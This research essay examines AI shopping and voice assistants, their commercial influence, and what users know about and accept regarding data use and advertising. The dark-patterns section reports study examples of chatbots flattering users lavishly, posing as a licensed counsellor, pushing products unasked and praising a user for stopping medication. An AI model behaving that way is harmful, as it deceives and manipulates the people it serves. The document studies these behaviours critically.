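Users have also been slow to adopt newer shopping assistants. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that 6.1% of one platform's users had adopted its assistant by July 2025. The rate was 12.8% in a top loyalty tier and 4.7% in a lower one. Because the platform's best customers were more likely to adopt the assistant, simply comparing adopters' spending with other users' would overstate the assistant's effect.

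Amazon's devices business also lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. That figure covers Kindle e-readers and Fire TV as well as Echo speakers, so it doesn't measure Alexa alone. Alexa may still have changed behaviour, since a company can change its customers' habits and still spend more on engineers and cheap hardware than those habits earn. But the losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that a smart speaker gives its maker easy control over what a household buys. They also give Amazon a strong reason to look for more revenue from Alexa.

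### Suggestions nobody asked for

A company can have its smart speaker make unprompted suggestions. Oliveto (2026), in *3 Reasons To Ditch Your Amazon Alexa Device*, gives the example of a person who asks Alexa to identify and play a song and then hears an offer for a music subscription. Alexa often begins such suggestions with "By the way". Owners can tell it to stop, but some have found that the suggestions return. Complaints in articles and online forums show that some people notice commercial prompts and resist them, in a few cases by giving up the device. Because of where they come from, these complaints can't establish how many owners mind the prompts or how many accept the offers.

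Alexa's Hunches feature is harder to judge. When it turns off a forgotten light, it saves electricity and earns Amazon nothing directly, but it gets people used to letting Alexa act without being asked. That could matter commercially if they later let Alexa reorder batteries or detergent on its own. Sun and colleagues cite research in which connected devices that automate purchases increased sales. But Genie, the assistant they studied, did not start conversations at the time, so unprompted suggestions can't explain the extra spending they measured on Tmall.

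### Alexa for Shopping

In May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with Alexa+ to form Alexa for Shopping, which runs in its app, on its website and on Echo Show smart displays. On 6 November Amazon began inviting some US customers to shop by text message and promised to extend the option to millions more within weeks. *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a customer can text that the dog food has run out and get suggestions back. The assistant can also set up a weekly grocery order, fill a cart and complete the purchase.

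With text, shoppers don't have to remember a spoken list, but their choice can still be narrow. Rijo's August article cites Workflow Labs research which found that Amazon's shopping assistant named about five products per reply, compared with about 50 on a results page. Amazon did not say in its November announcement whether the text conversations would carry advertising. Customers who join the waiting list also sign up for Amazon's marketing texts.

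Some of the new functions could make customers harder to steer. Alexa for Shopping can show a product's price history and buy an item automatically once its price falls to a level the customer has set. Setting a target price gives the assistant a rule that serves the household's interests. A weekly order, by contrast, is more likely to continue after the household no longer has a reason for it, because someone has to remember to change it.

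### Convenience or habit?

The records show that some people keep using voice assistants for months, especially for music and for small purchases they already make. But the records don't prove that habit is the reason. Someone who tops up a phone through Genie every month may do so because it is still the easiest way. The early Alexa buyers who ordered once and never again are evidence against a strong habit, at least for voice shopping in 2018.

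A randomised trial of defaults could separate habit from convenience. Suppose Amazon randomly chose which of two similar coffee brands, A or B, to offer first to households that had never ordered coffee through Alexa. When a household reordered, Alexa would add its previous brand to the cart. If 60% of households first offered A were buying A six months later, compared with 35% of those first offered B, the first offer would have determined the brand for about 25 households in 100.

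Amazon could then have Alexa name both brands and their prices at every order, for both groups. Any remaining difference would be due to past orders, no longer to the default. Some households might have come to like the coffee they knew, so Amazon could also discount the other brand and ask people to rate both. Households that kept ordering the more expensive coffee without preferring it would be doing so out of habit. The trial would need about 4,400 households in each group, a tiny fraction of Alexa's users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference around 50%.

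## What users know, expect and accept

People can consent to a use of their data only if they know about it and have a real chance to refuse. Researchers have tested both conditions by asking users, first about smart speakers and more recently about chatbots.

### What smart speaker owners knew

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 owners of Amazon or Google speakers, who had each kept a diary of their use for a week. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered getting a speaker but decided against it. Fifteen of the owners knew they could look up their past recordings, but only one had deleted any. Most treated the recordings as entertainment, and one parent liked to keep them as a record of how the children had sounded. Only two owners had used the mute button, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker.

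Owners gave two main reasons for not worrying. They thought nobody would find their lives interesting, and that storing everything they said would take too much computing power. Neither reason applies to commercial profiling, because a list of shopping requests takes up very little space and an advertiser can use it even if it is dull.

In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues asked 116 owners about recordings their speakers had made. Software in each participant's browser picked five of that person's recordings at random from Amazon's or Google's servers and played them to the participant, without the researchers hearing them. 48% of participants knew the companies kept recordings indefinitely, while 41% thought recordings were kept temporarily and 4% thought they weren't kept. More than half didn't know they could look up past recordings.

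The participants then judged possible uses of each recording.

| Use of the recording | Share of recordings for which owners found it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Quality control by a computer program | 15% |
| Quality control by an employee | 31% |
| Promotional offers from the speaker's maker | 49% |
| Extra functions from other companies | 50% |
| Promotional offers from other companies | 65% |

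Owners mostly accepted the use of their recordings to improve the assistant. They objected more to uses less related to answering their requests, as Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would predict. They were also more protective of recordings of children and guests than of recordings of themselves.

Some of these owners could not have given informed consent. When Malkin and colleagues surveyed them in February 2019, Amazon employees were already reviewing recordings, but the public didn't yet know. Amazon's privacy pages wouldn't have told owners much about advertising either. Three years later, Iqbal and colleagues still found no statement there that Amazon inferred advertising interests from Alexa requests.

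### Chatbots and their advertisements

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half (49%) used chatbots. Of all adults, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure.

Chatbot use has grown, but trust has not. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 use had risen to 49%, and the share with little or no confidence was still 59%. Pew had changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The newer wording leaves out people who tried one and stopped, so the real rise may be larger.

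Privacy concerns keep some people away, but lack of interest matters more. Among adults who didn't use chatbots, 60% called lack of interest a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Lau and colleagues found a more even split among people without smart speakers. Nine saw too little use for one, and eight objected on privacy grounds.

Many people also confide in chatbots without feeling entirely comfortable. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June used chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. But only 29% of these users were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, according to Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*.

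The available polls on advertising in chatbots come from commercial firms. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing* reports an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, in which 63% said advertisements in AI search results would make them trust the results less. Ipsos ran the survey in late January 2026, before ChatGPT had any advertisements, so respondents were predicting their reactions. Tang and colleagues' experiment supports the prediction only for labelled advertisements, so the loss of trust may depend on people noticing the advertisements.

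Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a more favourable result. In a February poll of 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, the vast majority said they would accept some advertisements in return for a free service. The two results are compatible, because people can trust a product less and still prefer it to paying. But the sample wasn't representative, and Forrester adds that acceptance depends partly on whether users believe the answers are unbiased.

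Other polls suggest that people object more to the use of their conversations than to advertising itself. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports that 25% of 1,000 American assistant users would keep an assistant's memory on but opt out of its use for advertising. Like the speaker owners in Malkin and colleagues' study, they accepted the data collection but not every use of the data. A Harris Poll in Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) found that 72% of American adults were concerned about chatbots using conversations to target advertisements. That total includes 28% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Adblock Plus also makes ad-blocking software, so it benefits from a high figure.

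### Indifference or resignation?

The privacy paradox is the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour. One explanation is that people value privacy less than they say. On this view, someone who calls targeted advertising creepy but keeps their smart speaker cares more about convenience than privacy.

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow offer a different explanation, "digital resignation", the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper says this sense of powerlessness can also discourage people from acting together to change what companies do, whether or not the companies intend that.

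Users' behaviour alone can't show whether they accept a company keeping their recordings. Suppose changing a privacy setting would cost Ana and Ben $3 each in time and lost features. Ana would pay $20 to stop the company keeping her recordings, but she thinks the setting has only a 10% chance of working, so she expects a benefit of $2. Ben trusts the setting completely but would pay only $2 for the same result, so neither of them changes it. If an independent body guaranteed that the setting worked, Ana would switch it on but Ben still wouldn't.

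The best evidence therefore comes from situations in which people believe they can refuse. One of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed felt unable to do anything about a phone that might be listening, but refused to buy a smart speaker because that was avoidable. Resignation explains both decisions, but indifference doesn't explain the refusal. Two speaker owners had once taken great care to protect their privacy but had given up. One of them said that finding alternatives to the big companies' services was "just too much to fight". Owners also doubted the controls they had. When the researchers asked how they would stop the speaker listening, nine thought first of unplugging it, and one said she understood electricity but didn't know what the mute button really did.

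Malkin and colleagues' survey contains evidence for both explanations. Only nine of the 116 owners had ever deleted a recording, but 78% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it. This suggests that the effort of deleting recordings by hand puts people off. But when the survey played recordings to owners and they only had to say if they wanted any deleted, 55% didn't. Owners who knew how to delete recordings but had never done so said they saw nothing worth deleting.

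The same survey suggests that ignorance is a third explanation. Of the 116 owners, 88 didn't know that they could delete recordings from the page where they could review them, so we can't judge how much they value privacy from the fact that they deleted nothing there. About a third of the 28 who did know had deleted something. Ignorance may also partly explain why so few of Amazon's customers used the option to keep voice recordings on the device.

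People may also care little about sharing some information but guard the rest. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, some from states that ban abortion and some from states that allow it. Participants considered chatbots riskier for privacy than search engines or period-tracking apps, citing dangers such as profiling, advertising and government surveillance. Most were still willing to share this health information because the answers were useful, except when asking about abortion. Some also held back about sexually transmitted infections, sexual orientation or gender identity.

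General indifference doesn't easily explain this exception, since the same people became more careful when a leak could lead to prosecution. Complete resignation doesn't explain it either, because people who thought nothing could protect them would have no reason to hold back. Withholding a question is the only protection that doesn't depend on the company keeping its word, but the user then doesn't get an answer. Few participants did more than limit what they disclosed or delete data afterwards.

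Many of them were also unsure or mistaken about how chatbot companies collect, share and delete data. Kaleva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who used chatbots for mental health support often assumed that HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, protected their conversations. People who believe this may share more than they would if they knew the rules, so their willingness to share isn't informed consent.

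OpenAI could provide a much better test than any of these interviews, because personalised advertising in ChatGPT is opt-in for British users and on by default for Americans. If 80% of Americans left it on but only 30% of British users opted in, the American figure would probably reflect the default more than people's wishes. The two countries differ in other ways, so it would be better still to randomly give new users in one country either a default setting or a neutral question about whether they want personalised advertising.

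### When manipulation looks like help

Users may also accept a product's influence because they take it for ordinary service. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this using conversational "dark patterns". They define these as manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer people towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not a developer intended this. They showed 34 regular chatbot users, all aged 18 to 29, pairs of replies to the same message, one containing a dark pattern and the other neutral. Without revealing this, they asked whether either reply felt manipulative.

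| What the chatbot did | Participants who found it manipulative (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Listed night lights and their prices when asked which colour of light helps people sleep | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 |
| Gave a very long explanation of a simple coding error | 19 |
| Praised the user's personal qualities lavishly | 17 |

Half of the participants didn't see the flattery as manipulative, and some took it for sincere politeness. Three didn't object to the product list. In another pair of replies, the chatbot congratulated a user on stopping their medication, and one participant called this "heart-warming". Shi and colleagues found that people generally missed dark patterns when the behaviour resembled a chatbot's normal help, when they were concentrating on the task, or when they trusted the model more than their own judgement.

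Some participants recognised a dark pattern and still accepted or even preferred it, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Their acceptance is closer to informed consent than that of users who mistake flattery for an honest opinion and may act on it. Someone who knows that praise is exaggerated can enjoy it without relying on it.

The high recognition rate for product promotion probably overstates what people notice in daily use. Shi and colleagues' participants could compare each reply with a neutral one and had just heard a question about manipulation. The chatbot also recommended products to someone who hadn't asked for any, which is much easier to spot than a biased answer to a request for a recommendation. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, most people missed the assistant's persuasion.

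### Influence that people can't report

The exact shares are uncertain because the samples are small. If Shi and colleagues had drawn their 34 participants at random from all young chatbot users, the 50% who recognised flattery would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The margin would be about 9 points for a similar share of Malkin and colleagues' 116 owners, compared with 1.6 for Pew's full sample. Neither Shi's nor Malkin's team sampled at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

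People who guard their privacy may also avoid surveys about it. Malkin and colleagues' participants had to install browser software that could read their smart speaker history, which probably put off the most cautious owners. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, but the cumulative response rate is 3%, and weighting by age or education can't fully correct for a reluctance to share information.

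People's answers to a survey can depend on what they are told first. CyberInsider reports a poll in which people heard how companies may handle chatbot data, and 58% then said they were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI. This result helps in judging what informed users would accept, but it doesn't show how many people already worry about this. Malkin and colleagues avoided mentioning privacy directly until the end of their survey, and 72% of their participants said they had never had any privacy concerns about their speaker. By then some participants had learned about the recordings from the survey, and 24% said they intended to take steps to protect themselves. Fewer people are likely to take such steps than say they will, and the same applies to the 78% who said they would turn on automatic deletion.

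People can't object to influence they don't notice. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions. People can therefore recognise some influence when researchers ask about it, but their answers can't show how much the advertisements changed their decisions, because nobody can observe what they would have chosen without the advertisements.

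Researchers can better measure informed acceptance by telling people about the influence and letting them choose again, as Salvi and colleagues did with sponsored books. A shop could run a similar test with real purchases. It would tell a random group of customers that a brand had paid for the assistant's recommendation, offer every customer a free return, and compare the return rates of those who were told and those who weren't.
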